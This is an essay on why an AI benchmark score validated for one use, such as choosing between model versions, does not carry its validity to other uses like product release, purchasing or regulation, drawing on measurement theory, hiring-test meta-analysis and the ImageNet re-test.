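# Why an AI evaluation score earned in one setting does not carry its validity into another

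## How one score comes to serve several decisions

An AI evaluation score summarises in one number how a system did on a defined set of test cases under a stated scoring rule. A benchmark is a shared set of test cases and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The cases might be exam questions, programming tasks or requests that a safe system should refuse, and the score is often the percentage the system got right. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier work to add two conditions for a benchmark: the cases should represent some task or ability, and a community of researchers must have adopted the set as a common basis for comparison.

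Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks to computer hardware, where buyers needed a way to choose among a growing range of machines, and government buyers in particular had to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s, language researchers began using benchmarks to guide development. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded a standard test for speech-to-text systems. Because the test was quick to run, researchers could make a change to a system and keep it if the score rose. They call this hill climbing, and much of AI development still works this way.

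People who don't build AI systems now rely on the scores as well. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describe benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new AI tools. They also expect benchmarks to matter a great deal under the European Union's AI Act, for instance in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. But developers, customers and regulators have different questions, and evidence that answers a developer's question may not answer a regulator's.

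### One number, three uses

In an invented example, a company is building an assistant that answers health questions from the public. Its engineers have written 500 test questions with agreed answers, and the assistant answers 460 of them correctly, a score of 92%.

The engineers use the score to choose between two versions. The older version answered 445 questions correctly, or 89%. The newer one got fifteen more right on the same questions with the same marking, so they keep it. For this purpose, the questions needn't closely resemble what the public will ask, as long as a better assistant tends to get more of them right. If the engineers choose the worse version, they spend a few weeks building on it and probably notice the mistake in a later round of testing.

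Some months later a manager has to decide whether to release the assistant, and she finds the 92% in the engineers' report. She reads it as a level, meaning that roughly nine answers in ten will be right. That reading requires assumptions the engineers never had to make. Members of the public would have to ask questions like the 500, even when they are frightened or leave out half their symptoms. "Correct" in the marking scheme would have to mean safe to act on. And the 40 wrong answers would have to be ordinary slips. If they include most of the questions about children's doses, she most needs to know that, and she cannot see it from the percentage. A doctoral student who works on medical benchmarks described a similar problem to Hardy and colleagues, saying that multiple-choice results for language models had not reflected the models' performance in clinical settings well.

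The company then sends the 92% to a health regulator to support its claim that the assistant is safe enough to allow. The regulator needs to know whether the rate of seriously harmful answers stays below some limit for everyone who might use the product. It cannot work out a rate of harm from the score, because the engineers' scoring rule did not separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Regulators also tend to have less opportunity than companies to try a system out before they decide.

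The decision context changed, while the score and the 500 questions stayed the same. The decision context is who acts on the score, what they decide with it and who suffers the consequences if it is misleading. The engineers used the 92% as a development score, which helps builders improve a system. The manager and the regulator treated it as a certificate, a score or finding that people use to justify trust in a system.

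Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call the manager's position the "decision-maker's dilemma". Leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for the settings they oversee, without clear evidence of where the value and risk lie. One of their examples is an "11% hallucination rate", the rate at which a model makes things up. Readers of that figure rarely learn what it is 11% of, for which users, or under which conditions. Schwartz and Waters want organisations to sponsor the testing forum they describe, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing tests. But their complaint about the missing denominator does not depend on the forum, and it also applies to the 92%.

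### Formative and summative evaluation

Evaluators of school curricula faced this problem long before AI developers did. Michael Scriven, a founder of evaluation as an academic discipline, distinguished two uses of evaluation, formative and summative, in a 1967 essay that appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). Formative evaluation takes place while a team is still developing a curriculum. The team might ask whether the lessons convey the difference between a prejudice and a political attitude, or take up too much teaching time. The results stay inside the institution developing the curriculum. Summative evaluation helps school administrators decide whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement over the alternatives to justify the cost of introducing it, and those results go to people outside the institution.

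The distinction came out of a disagreement that *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) recounts. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, held that evaluation contributes more while a course can still be changed than after it is on the market. Scriven thought this undervalued the final judgement. His counterexample was a group of successful but racist primary-school books from the late 1950s. It took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of the schools.

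Scriven also noticed that project teams seemed to believe they had met the demand for evaluation if they had evaluated something at some point during the project, a habit that foreshadows the trouble with AI scores. He wanted different people to do the formative and summative evaluations where possible, because an evaluator who comes to identify with a project easily loses the independence needed to evaluate it objectively.

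Clinton and Hattie insist that the difference between formative and summative assessment lies in how people use a test, not in the test itself. They repeat an analogy from Robert Stake, another evaluation theorist, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative. Teachers can likewise interpret any school test in either way. Hattie saw this with e-asTTle, a New Zealand assessment system he helped develop. Teachers had pressed for "formative assessments" but at first used the tests mostly for summative purposes, and they needed a good deal of training to draw both kinds of conclusion from the same results.

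So the manager in the example does nothing wrong just by using a test that engineers built for themselves. But she is using it for summative evaluation, and she needs grounds for a summative conclusion.

### Koyejo's grid and the idea of migration

In a 2026 essay Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, carries Scriven's distinction over to AI benchmarks and pulls apart two things that people tend to run together. One is who acts on the score, the team that builds the system or someone outside who must decide whether to trust it. The other is whether that person reads the score as relative (which system did better) or absolute (how good the system is). Crossing them gives a grid with four cells, which the health assistant can fill:

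| | Relative reading | Absolute reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Builder** | Engineers keep the version with 460 correct answers over the one with 445. | The company releases any version that scores above 90%. |
| **Outside decision-maker** | A clinic buys the assistant because it ranks above its rivals. | A regulator asks whether the assistant is safe enough to allow. |

Formative use usually falls in the engineers' cell at the top left, and summative use in the regulator's cell at the bottom right. In the clinic's cell, Koyejo warns that people may read a ranking as a verdict. In the cell with the company's 90% rule, a team may start using a development score as a pass mark.

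He calls this failure migration. It happens when someone takes a score that belongs in one cell and uses it in another without the validity that the new use requires. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score, so reuse counts as migration only when that support is missing. If the company also collected real questions from the public, asked doctors to mark the answers for danger, and found that the results supported release, then using its original test alongside that evidence would not be migration.

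The cells are a rough guide at best. Scriven's school administrators were outsiders making a comparison, which puts them in the same cell as the clinic, but they were right to compare because they were choosing between curricula. The early buyers of computer hardware were in the same position. Koyejo allows for this by letting purpose set the standard a score has to meet and treating the audience and the reading as only the usual signs of purpose. The manager's release decision also fits the grid poorly, for a different reason. She works for the builder, so she belongs in the top row, but her decision will affect people who had no part in the test.

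That matters because much of Koyejo's argument depends on who is harmed by mistakes. When engineers misread a development score, they pursue a nonexistent improvement and lose a training cycle. They chose that risk and can usually recover. When a system passes a release threshold it should have failed, the harm usually falls on its users. Koyejo claims only that development errors must pass through a release decision before they reach the public, and he grants that some release decisions carry low stakes.

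Koyejo concludes from this that development work can run on a rough signal. Scriven would have objected. Clinton and Hattie report that he listed among the common fallacies the idea that formative evaluation may be more informal than summative evaluation, because careless measurement midway sends a project in the wrong direction. The two positions are closer than they look, since picking the worse version once does little harm, but doing so ten times in a row produces a worse product. Koyejo can accept a rough signal because he assumes a separate check before release, which ought to catch whatever the engineers missed. If the manager relies on the engineers' own 500 questions, she removes that check, and her evidence will lack any kind of question they forgot to include.

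### What practitioners report

To learn how often a benchmark score decides a release, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. The team found them through professional contacts, recommendations and posts on LinkedIn and X. Nearly all were men, few had decided against using benchmarks, and all were describing their own conduct, which people tend to flatter. The study is useful for learning how practitioners reason, but not for estimating percentages. Koyejo is one of the study's authors, so his essay and the interviews are not independent evidence.

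All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on what a better score justifies. In research, an improvement on the benchmark was itself the achievement, and one participant said that an academic paper that fails to beat the benchmark will not get published. Product and policy staff wanted to know what systems can do in absolute terms. A policy researcher said that informing society's response to AI requires this knowledge, and that relative comparisons don't provide it. An engineer described a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70 and 80%. He could not tell from those scores whether to rely on the models now or wait until they reached 95 or 99%. If human lawyers scored 60%, the models would be doing very well.

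Low scores were more often a reason to stop a model than high scores were a reason to approve one. One research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This difference is reasonable. If the health assistant's score drops from 92% to 80% after an update, something has probably gone wrong, and the engineers can start looking for the cause without knowing how the 500 questions relate to real use. But a rise to 95% wouldn't show them how the assistant handles questions they left out of the test.

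The most direct remark on how common migration is came from a software developer in product work, who said that people look at benchmarks and make small code changes, but "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. If his experience is typical, the crudest form of the failure, releasing a product on a benchmark score alone, is rare. But he is one person, and his claim goes further than the rest of the study, since other participants did describe low scores halting work. Another participant said he gets very nervous when people call a model launchable on the strength of a benchmark, so he has presumably heard someone do it. When Hardy and colleagues coded the transcripts, they also tagged ten passages as describing a decision that someone made directly on a benchmark result, and three as concerning whether to use a model for a particular purpose, though one participant could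 account for several of these passages. Migration of this kind looks uncommon among product teams, but it does seem to happen.

Those interviews are now two years old, but later evidence is mostly consistent with them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. About 74% of the systems depended mainly on human evaluation, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed. Those teams relied on expert feedback or live comparisons between versions. Pan and colleagues drew heavily on their own networks and warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

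Companies that do not use benchmarks may have no better method of evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey, conducted from December 2025 to January 2026, of 27 AI product companies linked to one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Another nine relied solely on small sets of hand-picked examples that staff inspected, and only six used the results of live comparisons in further development. A company with no criteria of its own has little evidence with which to check a score that a model's developer advertises. These surveys describe how teams evaluate, but they do not measure how often a borrowed score decided whether a product was released.

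Benchmark developers also seem reluctant to rely on published benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said that published benchmarks played no part in their own safety evaluations for consequential decisions, which used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication, and one said he did not really know whether other developers had adopted his. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, cannot represent the industry. But Li and colleagues also point out that companies rarely share these internal evaluations or open them to outside scrutiny, while benchmark scores circulate freely. A buyer or regulator may therefore be relying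 on a score that the company itself did not trust for its own consequential decisions.

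## What each decision requires of a score

A buyer who sees a published score will probably want to know whether the test behind it is valid. Most measurement theorists would call that question incomplete until she says what she means to conclude from the score and what she will do next, because evidence that supports one conclusion can provide no support for another.

### Why theorists tie validity to a use

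Until the reforms that began in the 1970s, theorists matched kinds of validity to kinds of test (Shepard, 2016). An achievement test needed the right content, and a selection test needed to correlate with later success. But people can use a test's results for a purpose other than the one its label suggests. If a college uses a school-leaving exam to select students, it needs evidence that scores predict success at college, however well the exam covers the syllabus.

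Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, brought these kinds together. In a 1989 chapter he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". An inference is what someone concludes from a score, and an action is what they do because of it. Both need support, so nobody can finish validating a test without knowing what people will use it for.

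Messick (1987), in the book-length essay *Validity*, distinguishes the interpretation of a score from its use and argues that each can be defended on two grounds, evidence and consequences. For the health assistant from the earlier example, evidence for an interpretation would be a reason to think that its 92% reflects medical knowledge rather than a knack for the engineers' phrasing of questions. Evidence for a use would be a reason to think that assistants with such scores give safe advice once the public has them. Consequences matter for the interpretation because calling the score "medical competence" encourages patients to trust the assistant as they would a doctor. They matter for the use because releasing the assistant will help some people and hurt others. Messick treats all of this as one validity, which he calls construct validity. A construct is the property a test is supposed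 to measure.

### From answers to a decision

Messick's definition is hard to apply because it requires an overall judgement and offers little guidance on where to start. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned it into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out the claims that lead from the test answers to the decision, then checks whether they hold. Kane calls these claims an interpretation/use argument and sorts them into four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

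Scoring is the step from the assistant's answers to the count of 460 correct. It assumes that the marking criteria are right and that the markers apply them consistently. If the assistant names the right medicine for a feverish child but gets the dose wrong, the answer might still earn the mark under a crude scheme. The engineers can tolerate some crudeness because they mark both versions the same way, so much of the error cancels. The regulator can't, because he needs a count of dangerous answers, which the markers never recorded. This problem is easy to fix if the company kept the answers, because doctors can re-mark all 500 for danger without a new test.

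Generalisation is the step from the assistant's score on these 500 questions to its score on all the similar questions the engineers might have asked. If they had drawn the 500 at random from a large pool, the 95% confidence interval for its score on the whole pool would be 92% plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points. But the engineers wrote the questions themselves instead of sampling them from a pool, so this margin is only a rough guide.

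To compare the two versions, the engineers need to know how often one was right where the other was wrong. The newer version got 15 more questions right, and it could have done this by fixing 20 of the older version's mistakes and making 5 new ones. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. It could also have fixed all 55 of the older version's mistakes and made 40 new ones, a split that two equally good versions would match or exceed about 15% of the time. The scores are 89% and 92% in both cases, but the engineers have much better grounds for keeping the newer version in the first case.

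Extrapolation is the step from the kind of question engineers ask to the kind the public asks. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably on cases it has not yet encountered. When examiners test people, they know from long experience which abilities go together. For example, a doctor who can manage a rare heart condition can nearly always manage a sprained ankle. Burden asks what people should make of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. If AI systems can fail this way, a high score on hard medical questions is weak evidence about performance on easy ones, so evaluators need to test the easy ones too.

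The decision link leads from expected performance to an action. Even if the assistant will answer 92% of the public's questions correctly, the manager doesn't yet know whether to release it. For a pub-quiz app, 92% would be plenty. She needs a rule for how accurate the assistant must be, and that rule has to be based on the harm its mistakes would do, which no test of the assistant measures.

Writing out the links makes it fairly easy to see which ones a new use breaks. When the manager uses the engineers' score, extrapolation fails first, because the percentage itself now has to hold for the public. She also needs a new decision rule, because the engineers' rule was to keep whichever version did better. For the regulator, scoring fails too, and so does generalisation, because 500 questions are too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. A clinic abroad that already has good evidence from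 a similar clinic might only have to check extrapolation, for instance whether the assistant knows the local names of medicines. Reusing a score takes much less work when only one link has changed. But good evidence for three links does not support the fourth, so a large, carefully marked test can still be useless for a decision if its questions are unlike the ones that will come up.

### Who must justify a new use

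American testing organisations have turned this theory into a professional rule in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who will revise it, but NCME's *Testing Standards* still lists no later edition.

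The Standards tie validity to the proposed uses of a score and call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In their example, a school might use a mathematics test to place a student in a class, award a diploma or inform a college admission. Each use rests on a different claim: that the student will benefit from the class, has mastered the curriculum, or will cope with college work. Evidence that supports using the scores for placement doesn't justify using them to promote students or judge their teachers.

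Test developers must supply evidence for the uses they recommend. When someone interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation for that use", with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. The words "if necessary" mean that a user who can show that existing evidence applies to the new situation doesn't have to collect more.

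Under the rule, developers who have not evaluated a common or likely interpretation must still say so and caution users strongly against it. Reynolds (2026) does this in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* for a small benchmark of how models handle ambiguous instructions. He supports using it to diagnose test items, evaluators and named model configurations, but says that certifying a deployment or ranking vendors would each need separate evidence.

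These Standards concern tests of people and do not bind AI developers. They also assume that the user can do the work. A school district has its pupils' results and can follow the pupils for a year. A clinic that reads a benchmark score in an advertisement may have neither the questions nor the answers, and without them it cannot correct faulty scoring. I suggest that similar rules for AI require sellers who want outsiders to rely on a score to give them enough material to check it.

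### Objections to tying validity to use

Not everyone accepts the definition in the Standards. Bandalos (2018) writes in *Validity* that no definition currently satisfies everyone in the debate. The most radical critics are Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that validity is a property of a test. On their account, a test is valid for measuring something if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the results, so validity doesn't depend on who uses the test or why. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature whether a nurse or a brewer uses it, even if the brewer ruins a batch by choosing the wrong temperature.

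If they are right, someone can validate a benchmark once for everybody. The makers of a medical benchmark would show that medical knowledge drives the scores, and buyers and regulators could rely on that finding. But validation also becomes harder. A benchmark that averages a dozen unrelated tasks might predict customer satisfaction very well and still be invalid, because the average may not reflect any single property. "Safety" may not be a single property either.

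The manager would also gain little. Moving the score to a new setting would count as a bad decision made with a sound test rather than a loss of validity, but she would still have to find out how medical knowledge relates to dangerous advice. She also couldn't assume that the test would stay sound. If a new model had memorised the questions, its high score would come from memory, so the causal claim has to hold for the systems she is comparing.

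Cizek proposes a milder change in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. He thinks "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it, and that each needs its own methods. For the health assistant, measurement specialists would gather evidence that the 92% reflects medical knowledge. Whoever wanted to release the assistant would separately document the expected benefits and harms, the alternatives and the reasons for accepting the risk.

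Shepard defends the joint definition against this kind of split. She holds that interpretation and use are one idea, not a sequence of steps, because the context of use shapes a test's design from the beginning. The health example partly supports her view. The specialists couldn't complete their file without asking who would read it, because what "correct" should mean depends on whether the reader is picking a version or protecting the public.

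The Standards come close to Cizek's view in one case, though. A school district tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The test may well predict who will do better in kindergarten, and its developer has to show that it does. That wouldn't show that turning away low scorers is good for children, since the low scorers might gain the most from going. The Standards make the district responsible for evaluating that policy.

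For someone deciding whether to reuse a score, the dispute is mostly about terminology and who does the work. Borsboom and Cizek would apply a well-supported statement about what a test measures to more settings than Messick or Shepard would, but none of them would let the regulator approve the assistant on that statement alone. The practical risk in Cizek's version is that a company could gather the evidence on what the score means, advertise a "validated benchmark", and never gather the evidence needed to justify using the score.

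### When validity does travel

The best evidence that validity can carry over comes from hiring. For much of the twentieth century, personnel psychologists found that the same test predicted job performance well at one firm and hardly at all at another, even for similar jobs. They concluded that validity was specific to each workplace, so every employer needed its own study. From 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was chance error from small samples.

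To illustrate their reasoning, suppose a test correlates 0.25 with supervisors' ratings in every workplace in the country. Each employer estimates the correlation from 68 of its own staff, a typical sample size at the time. The estimates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about (1 − 0.25²)/√67, or 0.11. So 95% of employers will find a correlation between 0.03 and 0.47, and nearly half will miss statistical significance and may report that the test does not work at their firm, even though it works equally well at every firm.

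Schmidt and Hunter therefore pooled the studies and compared the observed variation with what chance would produce. If the reported correlations had a standard deviation of 0.13, their variance would be 0.0169. Sampling error would account for 0.0131 of that, or about 78%. Their rule of thumb was that once statistical artefacts such as sampling error explained three quarters of the variance, unmeasured ones probably explained the rest. Under this rule, an employer could then rely on the pooled result without running its own study.

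They also argued that the average was too low. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with them. Employers also see the performance only of people they hired. If they hired on the test, low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation among those hired understates how well the test would sort all applicants. In 1998, after correcting for both problems, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51, near the top of all selection methods.

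Paul Sackett and colleagues showed in 2022 that part of this correction was a mistake. Many of the studies had tested existing staff whom employers had selected without using that test, so few low scorers were missing. Analysts had still applied a correction suited to studies of newly selected applicants. Without it, the estimated validity of mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and structured interviews ranked highest at 0.42. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two random applicants gets the better worker about 67% of the time at 0.51 and about 60% at 0.31. Other personnel psychologists have contested the revision. In a follow-up, Sackett and colleagues urged employers to consider how much validity varies between studies as well as the average.

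The revision lowered the estimate but did not revive the belief that every workplace needs its own study. It does show how a borrowed result can be wrong. For decades employers relied on a figure that had been adjusted with a correction unsuited to many of the underlying studies. Having many studies did not prevent the mistake, because the same error affected the analysis of all of them.

The Standards accept this kind of generalisation if the pool of studies is large and represents the user's situation, and if the corrected results are consistent. A local study may then add little, and a small one may mislead, which favours reusing existing evidence. A clinic that tries the assistant on 40 of its own questions gets a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around a score of 92%, so it would do better to trust good evidence from a hundred similar clinics, if it existed.

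AI scores rarely meet those conditions. Schmidt and Hunter had hundreds of studies that linked test scores to job performance. An AI benchmark would need a similar body of studies linking its scores to results in use, but companies seldom share their internal evaluations, as Li and colleagues found. Job applicants' abilities also correlate with one another in much the same way from one decade to the next, whereas a new model may reach the same score by different means. Finally, employers needed only to rank applicants. A correlation of 0.31 is useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people, because the small advantage adds up, but it doesn't show whether any of the applicants is good enough. A developer who showed that benchmark scores correlate with safety in use would help the engineers and the clinic with their comparisons, but would still have to give the regulator a limit.

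### Five decisions and what they need

The findings so far have been of three kinds: order, level and bound. Order and level match Koyejo's relative and absolute readings, and a bound is a limit that a system's failure rate or ability does not exceed. Order is the easiest to establish and a bound is the hardest, and many misuses of scores consist of having one kind of finding when the decision requires another.

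*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposed questionnaire for documenting AI evaluations, describes how different purposes call for different test designs. Developers want fast tests that diagnose errors in detail. People choosing between models want tests that show clear differences between them on tasks like their own, and people deciding on deployment want tests that cover rare but serious failures. One evaluation may serve several of these purposes, but the priorities often conflict.

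The table below extends this to safety thresholds and public rules. A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires extra protection. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts and memory handling. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. The entries follow from the links in Kane's argument and from who bears the consequences of a mistake, and particular cases will differ.

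| Decision | What the score must show | Cases and system to test | Worse error | Who should test | How long the result lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between versions | Order | The same cases for both versions, in the same harness | Usually neither, though repeated wrong choices add up | The builders | Until the next version |
| Releasing a product | A level for ordinary quality and a bound on serious harm | Cases like the public's, with extra dangerous ones; the whole product as users will get it | Releasing a harmful product | People outside the building team, and outside the company if the harm could be grave | Until the product or its users change |
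| Buying a product | Order among the candidates, and a level on the buyer's own task | The buyer's own cases; the version and settings on sale | Buying a product that fails, if it is costly to leave | The buyer, or a tester whom the seller does not pay | Until the seller updates the product or the buyer's work changes |
| Judging a safety threshold | An upper bound on a dangerous ability | The hardest relevant tasks; the model with strong tools and full elicitation | Declaring a dangerous model to be below the threshold | People with no stake in the release and with full access to the model | Until someone retrains the model or finds a better way to use it |
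| Writing a public rule | A level or bound that means the same for every system under the rule | Systems from many developers; cases that reflect the harm in question | Depends on the harm; mistakes in either direction are slow to undo | People independent of all the regulated companies | Until a scheduled review, which new systems may overtake |

A manager deciding whether to release a product hopes for a high score. If her testers write clumsy prompts, the product looks worse than it is, and she errs towards caution. At a safety threshold, a low score is the reassuring result, so clumsy prompts make a dangerous model look harmless. A score from ordinary product testing is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

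If a release test includes additional dangerous cases, the testers have to adjust for them. Suppose questions about children's doses make up 2% of what the public asks but half of the test. The raw percentage of bad answers is then a poor estimate of the overall rate. To estimate that rate, the testers need to know how often people ask each kind of question and weight the results accordingly.

A public rule based on a score requires the most extrapolation, because it will apply to systems that nobody has built yet. Its writers can show that the score tracked some harm among the models they tested, but they have to argue, without direct evidence, that it will keep doing so in future models. Frequent reviews of the rule limit the damage if they are wrong.

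### The release rule

The release row asks for a bound on serious harm, and simple arithmetic shows how tight it has to be. Let each answer bring an average benefit b, let a fraction p of answers be dangerous, and let each dangerous answer do harm h. Over N answers the benefit is N × b and the harm is N × p × h. The number of answers cancels, and release does more good than harm only if

p × h < b, or equivalently p < b/h.

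The manager should release only if the failure rate times the harm per dangerous answer is below the benefit per answer. If the benefit is 1 unit and the harm is 1,000, the failure rate must be below 1 in 1,000. At exactly 1 in 1,000, a million answers bring 1,000,000 units of benefit and the 1,000 dangerous ones do 1,000,000 units of harm, so the net benefit is zero. At 1 in 2,000, the harm halves and the public gains 500,000 units overall.

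The assistant's 92% doesn't show whether it meets the limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. It got 40 of 500 questions wrong, and if all 40 answers were dangerous, the rate would be 80 times the limit. If only one was dangerous, the observed rate would still be twice the limit. And if the doctors who re-marked the answers found none dangerous, 500 questions would be too few to establish a rate as low as 1 in 1,000.

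By the same values, the 15 extra correct answers from the engineers' newer version are worth about 15 units, while one additional dangerous answer would subtract 1,000. A version can therefore be more accurate and still be a much worse product. Koyejo's view that a rough signal is enough for development needs qualifying, because where rare mistakes do most of the harm, the engineers should at least count those mistakes separately.

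The harm figure is a value judgement, and the limit falls in proportion as that figure rises. Someone who puts the harm at 10,000 has to set the limit at 1 in 10,000. The limit also depends on what people would use without the assistant. If they would turn to websites that give dangerous advice 2 times in 1,000, using the assistant avoids that risk, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000 for the same benefit. A company that relies on this argument needs evidence about the websites, which it can't get by testing its own product.

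An average failure rate can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose 20,000 of a million questions concern children's doses, and the assistant answers 4% of those dangerously but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. It then gives 800 dangerous answers about children's doses and 98 to other questions. The total of 898 is within the limit of 1,000, so the rule permits release, with a net gain of 102,000 units. But the parents get 20,000 units of benefit and 800,000 of harm. Declining the questions about children's doses would raise the net gain to 882,000. A regulator who has to protect everyone who might use the product would apply the rule to each group separately, which requires a failure rate for each group.

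## Reading a ranking as an absolute level

The manager needs a failure rate to apply the release rule, but the engineers' scores only rank two versions. A test can rank systems correctly and still give a very inaccurate measure of how good they are. Image recognition researchers found this in 2019, when they rebuilt their field's best-known test and ran the same programs on it.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

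ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress by the share of its test photographs that a program labelled correctly, and many came to suspect that programs had become fitted to those particular photographs. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to make a new test of 10,000 photographs. The new images came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the first set, and had been uploaded at around the same time. The researchers showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who picked out the ones that belonged to a given class. They also mixed in photographs from the old test, so that they could choose new ones that workers picked about as often as the old.

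Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But the order barely changed. AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and came 64th both times. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

By this formula, programs that scored 80% and 75% on the old test would score about 69% and 63% on the new one. Either test would lead to the same choice between them, but someone who had promised a customer 80% would fall about 11 points short.

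Recht and colleagues thought the fall was more likely due to slightly harder photographs in the new test than to programs being tuned to the old one. The most accurate programs were mostly recent ones, which researchers had had the most opportunity to tune to the old photographs, but they tended to lose slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude the possibility that tuning had caused about the same loss in every program. The fall was too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on 10,000 photographs is only about one point.

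Researchers drew three new test sets from the same pool of photographs and checked the labels in all three by hand. For the second and third sets, they used photographs that workers had picked more often. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. That spread of about 14 points is as large as the range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. Each score measures a program's accuracy only on that set of photographs, and a buyer's photographs will be different again.

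### When the order holds

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how levels can move while the order stays put, though they warn that it may not be the true explanation. Each photograph has a difficulty, each program has a skill, and the chance of a correct label depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program with skill s has an accuracy of

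Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a program with skill 2 scores 92% and one with skill 1.5 scores 86%. If the photographs get harder and μ rises to 0.5, the scores fall to 86% and 76%. The better program now has the score that the worse one had before, but it is still ahead. It will be ahead on any set of photographs, because both programs always face the same μ and σ.

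The model gives each program a single skill, so the same photographs are hard for all of them, but the two versions of the health assistant might struggle with different questions. Suppose 450 of the engineers' 500 questions use textbook phrasing and 50 are vague, the way frightened people write. The newer version gets 430 of the textbook questions and 30 of the vague ones right, for a total of 460. The older version gets 405 and 40, for a total of 445. If half of the public's questions are vague, the newer version will answer about 78% correctly and the older one 85%. The older version does better once more than about 22% of the questions are vague.

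Reversals like this seem to have been uncommon in image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data for many kinds of images, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet era kept their ranking even when researchers trained them from scratch on *ImageNot*, a dataset of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size.

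The exceptions matter to a clinic, though. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of medical tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can turn negative, so that programs that do better on familiar data do worse elsewhere. Noisy data can cause this when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are details with no bearing on the right answer. Their proof covers a simple linear classifier, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

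### Models that had practised for the test

Image classifiers on a given benchmark had usually learned from the same training photographs. Language model developers each choose their own training data, and some of it closely resembles the tests. A developer might, for instance, add question-and-answer exercises. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating, because the model never sees the test questions. They compare it to the runners who trained at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

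Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Among models trained with equal computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it again, using roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical ones for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and no significant difference between old and new remained. Models also moved in the ranking by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one model moved 21 places.

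A further experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues makes it unlikely that the newer models did better mainly because they had seen the test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the test scored how probable each model found each possible answer. When the researchers listed the answers to the same questions as multiple-choice options, the newer models had a large advantage because they were better at multiple choice.

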